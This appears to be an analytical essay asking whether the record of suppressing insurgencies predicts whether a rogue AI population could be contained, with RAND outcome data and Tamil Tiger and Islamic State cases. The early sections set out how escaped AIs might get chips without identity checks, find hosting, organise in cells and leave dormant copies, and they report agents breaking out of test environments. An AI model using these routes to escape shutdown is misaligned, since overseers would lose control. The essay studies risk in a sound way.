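# What the suppression of insurgencies and criminal networks suggests about containing rogue AI

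## The comparison and the argument built on it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation and against their wishes. A rogue AI population is many running copies of one or more rogue AI systems, whether or not they coordinate. No state has yet had to fight one, so some writers on AI risk guess how such a fight would go from the closest experience governments have, the suppression of insurgencies and criminal networks. An insurgency is an organised armed campaign by a non-state group against a government, usually from hiding. A criminal network is a lasting group that makes its money from illegal business, such as a drug cartel or a gang of hackers. Many of these groups have survived decades of pursuit in reduced form, and most of the societies around them have survived too.

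### What a rogue AI population would be

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, its weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and can run a second copy by loading the file again. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, so it can carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. An agent that escaped its operators' control would need compute, meaning hardware and time on it. It could rent compute with money from work, fraud or theft, or break into other people's machines. It would also have to stop the hardware's owners and the police from switching it off.

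*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, calls the result "rogue replication", meaning a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives its original task and keeps running without anyone's authorisation. The framework places this at the limit of what a deploying organisation can prevent. Once copies are running on many organisations' machines, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

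*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which models how AI populations grow, counts a new member only when another active system joins that can help add more. Copying weights to a disk, moving a system or restarting one does not add a member. A police operation could therefore reduce the population to zero by this count and still leave stored files from which it could start again.

Parts of this already work in tests. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) copied itself across four machines on three continents, though the targets were simple. According to Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), AI agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but full escape, with the AI running on hardware it found for itself, was still hypothetical in October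 2026. Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026) reported one such set of break-ins and breakouts, by 1,200 of OpenAI's agents in the spring and summer of 2026.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far AI agents still have to go. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one alive against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. These findings concern agents on machines that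 the company owns and can search. An agent in a stranger's data centre would face a different and possibly less attentive opponent.

### Containment and eradication

Eradication means removing a group so completely that nothing is left from which it could regrow. Containment means keeping a surviving group's size and harm below a stated level for as long as the pressure lasts. The remnant is whatever survives, and reconstitution is its regrowth.

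Cybercrime shows that a threat can be contained without being eradicated, which no government expects to achieve. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from criminals, viruses and other malicious software at trillions of dollars a year, but still calls it largely manageable because defenders find and patch weaknesses about as fast as attackers find them. Whether this counts as containment depends on how much harm is considered tolerable, so a claim that a group "is contained" means little unless it specifies that level. Trillions of dollars a year is tolerable if the test is whether society keeps running, but it fails most stricter tests.

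The same distinction appears in a plan for handling AI escapes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats containment as a stage before neutralisation. Responders first cut the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The AI may survive this, so responders must neutralise it before they lift the restrictions. Otherwise, a hostile AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start them once the pressure eased. Containment can also be ruinous. For the worst incidents, the paper's measures include shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. States have lived alongside contained insurgencies for decades, but people could not live without power for that long, so a rogue AI population would be containable in the same sense only if much milder measures were enough.

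In *Elias Schmied's Shortform*, Schmied argues against trying to hunt down and delete every copy of an escaped AI swarm. He thinks the hunt would be difficult and that there is a good chance the swarm would not be deeply hostile.

Catastrophic harm here means harm that society could not absorb and recover from, such as millions of deaths or the lasting loss of human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. The lower threshold of millions of deaths suits a comparison with insurgencies better, because nobody would describe a group that killed several million people as under control, even though that is far less than a tenth of humanity.

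### The 2024 comment

This form of the comparison goes back to a 2024 discussion of autonomous replication and adaptation on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers debate AI safety. The term refers to an AI's ability to copy itself, pay for its own operation and adjust to attempts to stop it. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety had called the full form of this ability a point of no return, while the researcher Richard Ngo thought the threat was overrated. A commenter, apparently Hjalmar Wijk, who does threat modelling and risk assessment at METR, defended a narrower claim. He considered AIs of roughly human ability in a world much like that of 2024 and asked what it would take to shut them all down.

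He assumed that the AIs had money and went through what else they would need, starting with chips. Large numbers of untracked GPUs, the processors that run AI models, were spread around the world in gaming computers and data centres, and many sellers and landlords asked for very little identification. (Another participant mentioned renting three machines with eight data-centre chips each the week before, without any identity check.) If governments tightened the rules, the AIs could recruit people to buy chips in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries or set up fake AI start-ups to place the orders. Even if the United States and its allies began confiscating gaming chips, a few countries with laxer rules would be enough.

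Next, the AIs would need somewhere to put the chips. The commenter thought they could probably find operators in many parts of the world who house other people's servers and ask few questions. Failing that, they could use ordinary office buildings, since running a model takes far less power than training one.

The discussion also included an estimate for a very large model of about 10 terabytes, split across 20 machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each and joined by an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte a second. Each token (a fragment of a word) requires the machines to pass along about 32 kilobytes, so the connection could carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second. Halving that to allow for losses gives 15,000, which would keep the chips at 20 to 25 per cent of their capacity. On these figures, the setup is borderline but probably works. However, offices seem a harder place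 to hide the largest models than the comment implies, because each machine can draw around 10 kilowatts at full load, and 20 of them would noticeably raise the electricity bill.

The commenter brought up insurgents at the step of his argument about evading the police. He imagined dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough labour to work out its own security, so that the methods that exposed one cell would not expose the next. He observed that insurgent groups and hacker networks seem very difficult to eliminate fully, even when their enemies spend heavily on it. That single sentence is the only historical evidence in the comment, and it names no specific case.

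A sceptic in the discussion objected that more labour makes an operation easier to detect, and that governments could more easily stop AIs from paying for compute than from committing crimes. The reply was that closing off legitimate compute would mean policing everyone who buys or rents a machine with eight chips. That answers the second point better than the first, since a cell small enough to escape notice may also be too small to do much.

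The commenter seems to have accepted something like this, because he claimed only that rogue AIs might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. He did not claim that they would obtain even 5 per cent of the world's GPUs. He expected the world to shut them out of most of the supply, and their position to worsen as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips with more care. He also did not claim that they could take over or do significant damage, which he thought would probably require further abilities, many more resources, or already being inside key areas such as the military. He did not think the field should give most of its attention to the threat of fairly dim agents causing a massive disaster by copying themselves.

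Others have since made similar comparisons. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), the research organisation RAND called the scenario of a 2025 crisis exercise "Robot Insurgency". In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang asks how populations of AI agents might keep one another in line, and proposes borrowing from research on counter-insurgency and antibiotic resistance. He describes this as the more speculative part of his paper.

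### From a warning to a case for optimism

The 2024 comment can serve as the start of a longer argument, which runs like this:

1. States often fail to eradicate insurgencies and criminal networks, even after long and expensive campaigns.
2. States usually hold the harm from these groups to a level that society survives.
3. A rogue AI population would resemble these groups in the relevant ways.
4. So a rogue AI population would probably persist, and states could probably contain it.

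Without the second premise, the first and third support a warning that nobody should let a capable AI escape on the assumption that the authorities can deal with it afterwards. This is how the commenter used history. Adding the second premise makes the same record reassuring. Societies have lived for generations with enemies they could not eliminate, so an escaped AI might become another chronic problem, like cybercrime. The commenter did believe that the world could limit the scale of rogue AIs, but he based this on the expectation that legitimate owners would hold nearly all the chips, not on the fate of any insurgency.

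The same discovery about rogue AIs could also make one half of the conclusion more likely and the other less likely. If rogue AIs turn out to be better than insurgents at hiding and quicker to replace their losses, they are more likely to persist than the human record suggests, and less likely to be contained. If they turn out clumsier, or more dependent on things that governments control, they will be easier to contain and may even be possible to eradicate. The optimistic argument holds only if rogue AIs are capable enough to survive a manhunt but not capable enough to grow in spite of it. Perhaps the first ones would fall within that range, but we can't learn from the record of insurgencies how wide it is, or how long an improving technology would stay inside it.

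The word "usually" in the second premise is also a problem, because a high rate of past success is less reassuring when a single failure could be irreversible. When a government loses to insurgents, its people may suffer terribly, but the rest of the world carries on and can send help. A rogue AI population spread across the world's data centres might leave no country unaffected and able to help.

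The opposing view is that one capable AI could be impossible to bring back under control once it gets loose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, warn that there may be no way to regain control once copies of an unleashed agent are running in scattered data centres. More recently, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that rogue agents could take over the internet (*Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, IBTimes UK, November 2026).

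The two sides disagree partly because they have different AIs in mind. The commenter's claim concerned AIs of about human ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned mainly with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both could be right about their own case. The definition of loss of control that Gruetzemacher takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report allows for both, since it includes situations in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". He adds that preparation can move a situation from "impossible" to "extremely costly", for instance if engineers fit power plants with physical shutdown switches that no software can override. So whether people can regain control may depend on what they do beforehand as well as on how clever the AI is.

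It remains disputed whether states could contain a rogue AI population and, even if they could, whether the contained population would stay non-catastrophic. Reducing an insurgency to a few hundred fighters usually limits the damage it can do. The link between size and harm may be looser for AI, because a small number of copies could become more capable or find a weapon that a small group could use.

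### What the analogy needs

The argument now depends on the third premise, and in particular on the phrase "in the relevant ways". Rogue AIs would meet the same fate as insurgents only if whatever caused that fate is also present in the AI case, or if something else there has the same effect. Both would hide, work in cells, raise money illegally and exploit borders, but none of these resemblances shows that this condition holds.

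Suppose an insurgency survived because villagers fed its fighters and kept quiet about them. A rogue AI population might get similar help from server providers who don't ask what their customers are doing, but applying the case to AI would require evidence that this help protects it as well as the villagers protected the fighters. If the insurgency survived because new recruits replaced the dead, the case applies to AI more easily, since software can replace a lost copy in the time it takes to load a file.

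The causes of limited harm need the same treatment, and here the comparison looks weaker. An insurgent leader may hold back because he hopes to govern the country, or because he fears what the state would do to his family. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that a rogue AI would have different motivations and might be impossible to deter or threaten. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on how intelligence analysts might detect such an AI, argues more broadly that existing threat frameworks assume human motives, human timescales and the limits of human minds and organisations, and that an autonomous AI breaks all of these assumptions. If past groups did limited harm because they were afraid or slow, that is not evidence of how much harm an opponent that is neither would do.

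Some of the differences favour the state. A guerrilla can live for months on rice in a forest, whereas an AI needs chips and electricity every second it runs, and people make and sell both. Whether the state has the advantage overall depends on why each historical group survived, why its harm stopped where it did, and whether the same causes would apply to copies of a program, so counting similarities and differences can't settle it.

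## How insurgencies and terrorist groups have ended

Researchers, mostly at RAND, have made several counts of how insurgencies and terrorist groups ended. These counts include the groups that lost, so they are a fairer test than the few famous survivors that people tend to name when they argue that insurgents are almost impossible to eradicate. Judging by these counts, the premise that states often fail to eradicate such groups but usually contain them is too pessimistic about small groups and too optimistic about large ones.

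### The counts

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) covers 648 terrorist groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. It defines a terrorist group as a non-state organisation that uses violence against noncombatants to frighten an audience for political ends. Jones and Libicki recorded each group's size, aims, ideology and home country, and judged the main reason for the end of each group that had ended. By 2006, 244 groups were still active and 404 had ended. Of the 404, 136 had splintered, meaning that their members had joined other groups or started new ones. Jones and Libicki excluded these from their percentages because the terrorism continued. Of the remaining 268, politics ended 43 per cent, policing 40 per cent, victory 10 per cent and military force 7 per cent.

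"Politics" here includes peace treaties, such as the accords that the FMLN guerrillas in El Salvador signed with the government in 1992, after which they became a legal party. It also includes groups that gave up violence without a treaty, such as a French left-wing group that briefly turned to terrorism over the American war in Afghanistan and then returned to peaceful protest. "Policing" means that police and intelligence services arrested or killed key members.

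Insurgencies are usually larger and deadlier than terrorist groups. For RAND's *How Insurgencies End*, Connable and Libicki (2010) started from an existing list of 127 internal conflicts, dropped 51 that looked more like coups or brief uprisings, and added 13 others. Each conflict on the original list had killed at least 1,000 people in total and an average of at least 100 a year, with at least 100 dead on each side. RAND analysts, most of whom knew the region or the conflict, then classified the outcomes and answered two rounds of survey questions in 2006. Of the 89 insurgencies, governments had won 28, insurgents had won 26, 19 had ended in a mixed result such as a negotiated settlement, and 16 were still going on.

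*Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) examines 71 insurgencies that had begun and ended since the Second World War. Thirty came from an earlier RAND study, and a companion volume of case studies describes the 41 new ones, dividing each conflict into phases and classing the outcome as a win for one side or the other. This sample can help explain why governments win or lose, but it can't show how often groups persist, because it leaves out every war that was still going on.

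Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2020) extended the record by a decade with the newest of these datasets, described in *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016*. It lists 760 groups and uses the Global Terrorism Database instead of RAND's records of attacks. Hou and colleagues found religious groups more resilient than others after 2001. This fits the earlier count by Jones and Libicki, who found that only 32 per cent of religious groups had ended, against 62 per cent of all groups. Some of the 2020 paper's other results contradict earlier work. For example, it found that a group is more likely to fail after its leader's demise.

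### Destroyed, settled, active or victorious

To say that such groups "survive" can mean several different things. The two RAND studies that included unfinished campaigns allow a rough separation.

| Outcome by 2006 | Jones and Libicki: 648 terrorist groups | Connable and Libicki: 89 insurgencies |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed or defeated | 127 (20%) | 28 (31%) |
| Settled or gave up violence | 114 (18%) | 19 (21%) |
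| Still active | 244 (38%) | 16 (18%) |
| Victorious | 27 (4%) | 26 (29%) |
| Splintered | 136 (21%) | No such category |

Of the 268 terrorist groups that ended without splintering, police or soldiers defeated 127, or 47 per cent, which suggests that it is not rare for states to destroy such groups. But among the groups strong enough to fight an insurgency, Jones and Libicki report that nearly half of those that ended did so by settlement and a quarter by winning. They give both 19 and 25 per cent as the share defeated by military force.

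However, "destroyed" in the table does not necessarily mean eradicated. Jones and Libicki counted a group as over once it no longer existed or no longer used terrorism, even if a few members remained who might begin again. Defeated insurgents sometimes return. Connable and Libicki give the example of the Shining Path, a Maoist movement that Peru roundly defeated in 1992 but that re-emerged about ten years later. They think it returned because Peru never dealt with the rural grievances behind the revolt.

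Groups counted as "still active" can be strong. The 16 insurgencies that were unfinished in 2006, for example, included the one in Iraq, which was then near its worst. Neither study has a category for groups that survive at a low level, which is the outcome the optimistic argument about rogue AI most depends on.

Three of those 16 would now each belong in a different row of the table. Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, the FARC guerrillas in Colombia signed a peace agreement in 2016, and the Taliban took Kabul in 2021. In 2006, all three could have seemed impossible for a government to destroy or satisfy, so a group's long survival is weak evidence of how its conflict will end.

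The typical insurgency lasted about ten years. Those that reached a decisive turning point around then usually took until about the sixteenth year to fade out. Of the 73 insurgencies that had ended, 14 lasted more than 16 years. For terrorist groups, size was the best predictor of lifespan. In Jones and Libicki's statistical analysis, a group's peak membership explained 32 per cent of the variation in lifespan, and adding all their other factors, including ideology, national income and type of government, raised this only to 34 per cent. Larger groups lasted longer, though this may be partly because groups that last have more time to recruit.

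### The groups that die young

All these figures leave out many groups that failed early. Connable and Libicki acknowledge that many would-be insurgencies fail before they meet the threshold for inclusion, and that this may bias their results. They also cite one historian's estimate that every Latin American uprising modelled on Castro's revolution in Cuba failed so completely that even the names are lost.

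Counting the movements that police broke up early could greatly raise the governments' success rate. If, for illustration, there were two such movements for each of the 89 insurgencies on the list, the governments' record would rise from 28 wins in 89 (31 per cent) to 206 in 267 (77 per cent). Nobody knows the real ratio, so we can't say how often states eradicate armed movements if we count from the day the first members meet.

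Researchers' inclusion rules sometimes leave out groups that failed early. START's *Data Collection Methodology*, which sets the rules for a University of Maryland dataset of violent organisations, excludes individuals and ad hoc groups that lack the key characteristics of an organisation, such as clear boundaries. This makes sense for a study of organisations, but a loose band of conspirators is also the kind of group most likely to collapse after its first arrests.

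Nearly two-thirds of the groups in Jones and Libicki's data had fewer than 100 members. The data could still easily miss local groups that formed and ended before 1998, because until then the RAND records they used covered only international attacks. The records also came from news reports, which Jones and Libicki suggest may be one reason so many of the small groups in their data come from rich countries, where there are more journalists to report on them.

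Ordinary police work eradicated some of the small groups that made it into the data. The Black Liberation Army, which former members of the Black Panther Party founded in 1971, carried out about 20 ambushes of American police officers. By 1974, 18 of its members were in prison and the attacks had almost stopped. The United Freedom Front claimed about ten bombings around New York in the early 1980s, and the police arrested all seven of its known members in 1984 and 1985. In general, policing worked well against groups of fewer than 1,000 members and almost never against larger ones. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time.

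Some biases have the opposite effect and make armed groups look less durable than they are. When members of a broken group regroup under a new name and researchers miss the connection, they record one group as destroyed and another as new. Paul and colleagues also included only finished wars, which left out the most persistent insurgencies. I still expect the missing early failures to matter more, because starting an armed group is much easier than keeping one going.

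### Sanctuary, sponsors and time

A sanctuary is a place where a group can live and recover because its enemy cannot or will not reach it. Connable and Libicki distinguished between countries that willingly sheltered or at least tolerated insurgents and countries that could not keep them out. They also recorded whether a foreign state gave the insurgents support, such as money, weapons or training, and whether it later stopped. The following figures come from their tables and cover only the 73 finished insurgencies.

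| Insurgents' situation | Finished insurgencies | Insurgents won |
|---|---|---|
| Willing or tolerant host | 42 | 20 (48%) |
| Unwilling host | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| No sanctuary | 21 | 3 (14%) |
| State support that continued | 27 | 19 (70%) |
| State support that ended | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Support from non-state groups only | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| No outside support | 17 | 1 (6%) |

Connable and Libicki suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could be chance in samples of this size. The gap in win rates between insurgents with a willing host and those with no sanctuary is clearly larger. But insurgents whose hosts did not want them won no more often than the average for all finished insurgencies, which was 36 per cent. So a friendly host government may help insurgents more than the hiding place does.

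The contrast between continued and withdrawn support is the sharpest in the table, and Connable and Libicki call the effect of withdrawal one of their most robust findings. But it doesn't prove that losing a sponsor causes defeat, since sponsors may also drop clients who are already losing. The Greek civil war shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The communist insurgents relied on bases and supplies in Yugoslavia until its leader, Tito, closed the border in July 1949, and by the end of the year they had lost. By then, however, the Greek army had grown to nearly 200,000 men and had a better commander, while the insurgents, with about 20,000, had switched from guerrilla raids to holding ground. They might have lost that year even with the border open.

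Of the twelve finished insurgencies that lasted more than 20 years, governments won seven, insurgents won three, and two had mixed results. This is slight evidence against the view, held by many writers on guerrilla war, that time favours insurgents because they only have to avoid losing until the government gives up. Twelve cases are not many, and Connable and Libicki call the link between time and outcome weak.

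Foreign help did not obviously improve a government's chances. Governments with direct outside help, such as foreign troops or air support, won four wars and lost five, while those without significant outside help won 22 and lost 17. This doesn't mean the help did harm, since a government that is winning has less need to ask for it. But foreign help does make a government depend on the patience of another country's voters. In Vietnam, American and South Vietnamese forces largely defeated the Vietcong insurgency after its Tet Offensive in 1968, but the offensive also broke American support for the war. The United States withdrew, and North Vietnam's regular army conquered the South in 1975.

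The argument in the 2024 comment on rogue AI relied heavily on separate cells, each working out its own security. Connable and Libicki found that loosely networked insurgents did no better than those with a clear chain of command, and if anything did worse. The Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla movement in Uruguay, had a similar design to the one in the comment. They had columns of 30 to 50 people, divided into cells of five to ten. Each column could gather its own intelligence and keep its own supplies, so in theory a single surviving column could rebuild the movement. The army responded with mass arrests and selective disappearances, and by 1972 the movement was severely weakened and its main leaders were in prison. (One of its imprisoned members, José Mujica, won Uruguay's presidential election in 2009.) Networks may still be better at surviving than at winning, and survival is the more relevant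 question for AI, but the Tupamaros show that a cell structure does not guarantee survival.

There is some evidence that restraint helps insurgents win. Insurgents who avoided killing innocent civilians won 14 decided conflicts and lost eight, whereas those who used terror indiscriminately won five and lost 11. Desperate groups may be more inclined to kill indiscriminately, so some of the difference probably reflects existing weakness. Still, a group that depends on the public has a practical reason to limit its violence.

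All of these results rest on the judgement of RAND analysts, who in most cases already knew how the war had ended when they described its features. An analyst who knows that a group lost may be more likely to call its sponsor half-hearted. The effects of sanctuary and state support are large enough that those findings probably hold despite this problem. I put much less weight on the findings about time and structure.

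### The defeat of the Tamil Tigers

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, formed in the 1970s to fight for a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority, and were at war with the government from about 1983. After a ceasefire in 2002, they ran a large part of the north almost as a separate country, with courts, police and taxes. Velupillai Prabhakaran controlled both the military and political wings and had what Connable and Libicki describe as a cultlike following. All this made the Tigers unusually strong, but it also gave the army a territory to conquer and a command to destroy, which a scattered guerrilla movement would not have done.

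The Tamil Tigers had no friendly land border to retreat across. Tamil areas of southern India had sheltered them in the early years, but India turned against them after a Tiger suicide bomber killed its former prime minister Rajiv Gandhi in 1991. In 2004 their commander in the east broke away with many of his fighters and later sided with the government. Tamils living abroad still sent money, but the weapons it bought had to arrive by sea. In 2006 and 2007 the Sri Lankan navy tracked down and sank cargo ships that the Tigers used as floating arms depots, some hundreds of miles out in the Indian Ocean. After that the Tigers struggled to replace the shells and heavy weapons they were using up.

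The army took the east in 2007 and then advanced through the north. In January 2009 it captured Kilinochchi, the Tigers' administrative capital, and drove the remaining fighters towards the north-east coast. Hundreds of thousands of civilians went with them. The Tigers kept people from leaving and shot some who tried, while the army shelled areas it had declared safe. The fighting ended in May 2009 on a small strip of beach, where Prabhakaran and most of his senior commanders died.

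Estimates of the civilian deaths differ widely. United Nations staff in Sri Lanka counted about 7,700 between August 2008 and 13 May 2009, excluding the last days and any deaths they could not verify. In 2011 a panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General reported credible estimates of as many as 40,000. An internal UN review in 2012 cited information that more than 70,000 people were unaccounted for. The government said during the offensive that its policy was to cause no civilian casualties. Many governments would be unwilling to fight a campaign that killed even the lowest of these numbers, so the Tigers' defeat is better evidence that a state can defeat an insurgency this way than that most states would.

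Connable and Libicki were finishing their study just as the war ended, and they used their other cases to forecast what would follow. They thought the insurgency was probably finished but the conflict would continue, most likely with another five to ten years of negotiations and amnesties and at least one extremist splinter group or a set of dormant cells. Instead, the government negotiated with nobody, and no splinter group restarted the war. In 2014 soldiers killed three men whom the government accused of trying to revive the Tigers, but no larger revival followed.

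The Tigers' overseas network of fundraisers and arms buyers survived. Kumaran Pathmanathan, for years their chief arms buyer, announced in May 2009 that the Tigers would stop fighting. He then claimed the leadership, but agents seized him in South-East Asia that August and took him to Sri Lanka. Many supporters abroad turned to political campaigning, and in 2010 some of them formed a "transnational government" that promised to use only peaceful means.

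There are several plausible reasons why this network did not restart the war, and it is hard to say which mattered most. The army it existed to supply was gone. Sri Lanka held about 12,000 former fighters in "rehabilitation" camps and kept a large garrison in the north, so anyone recruiting there would have had to do it close to soldiers. Many of the countries where the network raised money had banned the Tigers as terrorists. The network still had money and contacts, but these could not replace the trained fighters, experienced commanders and territory in which to rebuild, all of which the Tigers had lost at about the same time.

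### A corrected premise

For insurgents and terrorist groups, the first two premises of the optimistic argument should read more like this:

1. States often destroy armed groups while they are small, mostly through policing. Once a conflict has killed a thousand people, governments win outright only about three times in ten, and even then a remnant may survive and regrow.
2. States often contain large insurgencies, but not reliably. Insurgents won 26 of the 73 that had finished, or more than a third.

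Under the revised first premise, much depends on how early the state acts. The scenario in the 2024 comment has dozens or hundreds of cells, and police have often defeated human groups of that size. But it is unclear what should count as a member when a group consists of copies of a program, and a group that can copy itself quickly may not stay small long enough for the comparison to be useful.

As for the second premise, an insurgent victory is not always a catastrophe. Several of the 26 were colonies winning independence, and most of the societies involved carried on under new rulers. Cambodia is the exception. The Khmer Rouge began as an insurgency in 1968, took power in 1975, and over the next four years caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people, roughly a fifth or more of the population.

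## The Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, 2007 to 2026

The Islamic State is a jihadist group that governments have suppressed twice. Between about 2007 and 2011, American and Iraqi forces reduced its predecessor to a small remnant, but the group regrew and captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014. A US-led coalition took back the last of its territory in March 2019, and the group has fought from hiding since. RAND's counts do not separate out this kind of low-level survival, so this section follows a single case over almost twenty years.

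| Date | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 5,000–10,000 (Iraq only) |
| 2010 | 1,000–2,000 (Iraq only) |
| Late 2012 | About 2,500 (Iraq only) |
| September 2014 | 20,000–31,500 |
| 2018 | 20,000–30,000 |
| 2020 | More than 10,000 |
| Late 2025 | About 3,000 |

The US State Department made the first two estimates, Iraqi and American officials the third, the CIA the fourth, and the United Nations the rest. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported the 2018 figure in *UN report*, and the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) gives the latest. Some figures count all members and others only fighters, and all are guesses about people in hiding, so only large changes mean much.

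### The first round

The group began as al-Qaeda in Iraq, which bombed American troops, the new Iraqi government and Shia civilians. An American air strike killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006, and that October his successors proclaimed an "Islamic State of Iraq".

By then many of the Sunni tribes that had sheltered the group had turned against it, because it had killed their sheikhs and taken over their smuggling routes. Tribes in the western province of Anbar began to fight it in 2006, in what became known as the Awakening. By 2008 the United States was paying about 100,000 local men around $300 a month each to guard their neighbourhoods. Some of these "Sons of Iraq" were former insurgents who knew which of their neighbours belonged to the group. The United States also sent about 30,000 extra troops in 2007, and its special forces used information from the phones and prisoners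 they took in one raid to find the targets of the next.

Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles deaths from news and official records, recorded about 26,000 civilian deaths from all violence in 2007 and about 4,200 in 2011. In April 2010 American and Iraqi forces killed the group's two top leaders. That June the American commander, General Ray Odierno, said that they had killed or captured 34 of its 42 senior figures in about three months. John Brennan later said, as CIA director, that the group had shrunk to perhaps 700 adherents. It could still kill 100 people in a day with bombs, but it no longer threatened to take over any part of the country.

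### Why the first containment failed

The last American combat troops left Iraq in December 2011, taking with them most of the surveillance, helicopters and raiding teams that had kept the group small. The Iraqi government had begun taking over payments to the Sons of Iraq in late 2008. It promised to hire about a fifth of the men into the security forces and find civilian work for the others, but many never got a job, and some went unpaid for months. Meanwhile the group was murdering the men who had fought it. The lost income and the danger both discouraged former informers from helping the government.

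Sunni anger at Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, whose government relied on Shia parties, made this worse. Within days of the American departure, the authorities issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice-president. Protests spread through Sunni provinces from December 2012, and the mass arrest of Sunnis was among the main complaints. In April 2013 security forces killed dozens of people at a protest camp in Hawija, and at the end of that year they cleared another in Ramadi. Days later the group's fighters controlled much of Fallujah.

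The group drew experienced men from prisons. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who became leader in 2010, had spent most of 2004 in American detention at Camp Bucca, where militants met, recruited and made plans. In July 2012 the group announced a campaign to free its prisoners. Over the next year it attacked several Iraqi jails, the last of them Abu Ghraib, where it freed more than 500 inmates.

The remnant found a sanctuary in Syria. After the uprising against President Bashar al-Assad began in 2011, Baghdadi sent a Syrian member, Ahmed al-Sharaa, across the border to start a branch there. The two men fell out in 2013 and Sharaa kept his own organisation, but Baghdadi's group took Raqqa and later most of Syria's eastern oilfields. There it could train, tax and rearm out of Iraqi soldiers' reach. Assad had not invited the group, but a government that has lost control of half its country may be almost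 as useful to insurgents as a friendly one.

It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed to the regrowth. Iraq Body Count recorded about 4,600 civilian deaths in 2012, hardly more than in the year before, and about 9,900 in 2013. If the American departure had been enough on its own, deaths would probably have risen faster. They jumped only in 2013, the year of the crackdown on protests, the largest prison break and the expansion into Syria. But continued American raids might have kept the group too weak to take advantage of these events.

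If the group had about 1,000 fighters at the end of 2011 and 20,000 to 31,500 by September 2014, it doubled roughly every seven months. That probably overstates how fast it could grow on its own, since many people joined only after it had won. It attacked Mosul in June 2014 with perhaps 1,500 men, and a garrison many times larger on paper collapsed within days.

### The second round

At its height the Islamic State ruled perhaps eight million people. It massacred prisoners, and a UN inquiry found that it committed genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq. The death toll was far below the level of catastrophic harm, but it shows how much damage a group can do after a government has apparently contained it.

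From 2014 the coalition bombed the group while Iraqi soldiers, Kurdish forces and militias fought it on the ground. Iraq retook Mosul in July 2017. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led militia that became the main American partner in Syria, captured the group's last village in March 2019. The SDF then guarded thousands of captured fighters, and tens of thousands of women and children in camps, the largest of which was al-Hol.

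Assad's government fell in December 2024 to rebels led by Sharaa, the man Baghdadi had sent to Syria 13 years earlier. The Islamic State picked up anti-tank missiles, mortars and artillery from the old army's stores, but it faced a new government that wanted to destroy it. According to the UN Security Council's monitors, Syria arrested at least 278 suspects, broke up 23 cells and disrupted 45 planned attacks in the new government's first year. Syria joined the coalition in November 2025. Islamic State members had also infiltrated the new security forces. In December 2025 a recent recruit with reported links to the group killed two American soldiers and a civilian near Palmyra.

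The UN monitors counted more attacks in Syria as 2025 went on. They reported more than 90 in July, according to Long War Journal's *UN report shows Islamic State and Al Qaeda exploiting post-Assad chaos*, and at least 129 in their next report, which covered June to November. Nearly 70 per cent of those 129 were against the SDF. In Iraq, attacks were at an all-time low. The Islamic State had lost four of its nine provincial leaders there and five of its seven branch heads, and was finding it harder to fill senior posts.

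In January 2026 Sharaa's forces took over north-eastern Syria, and the SDF withdrew from about a dozen prisons and camps. About 200 detainees escaped from the prison at Shaddadi, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2026), an American oversight report. Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the UN Security Council, gave the number as at least 120. Government forces recaptured most of the escapees. As many as 20,000 people left al-Hol, which closed in February, and in August a United Nations official told the Security Council that the whereabouts of thousands were still unclear. Many were children or had never fought. But the Islamic State had been recruiting in al-Hol and the prisons for years, intending to use people after their release, as it had after Camp Bucca.

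The last American troops left Syria in April 2026. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, told the Senate that Islamic State attacks in Iraq and Syria were at their lowest since 2013 and had fallen by 70 per cent since 2023. The Lead Inspector General reported that attacks in Syria had declined after the Americans left. In Iraq, American military intelligence found the group too weak to exploit the war between the United States and Iran, which had begun in February.

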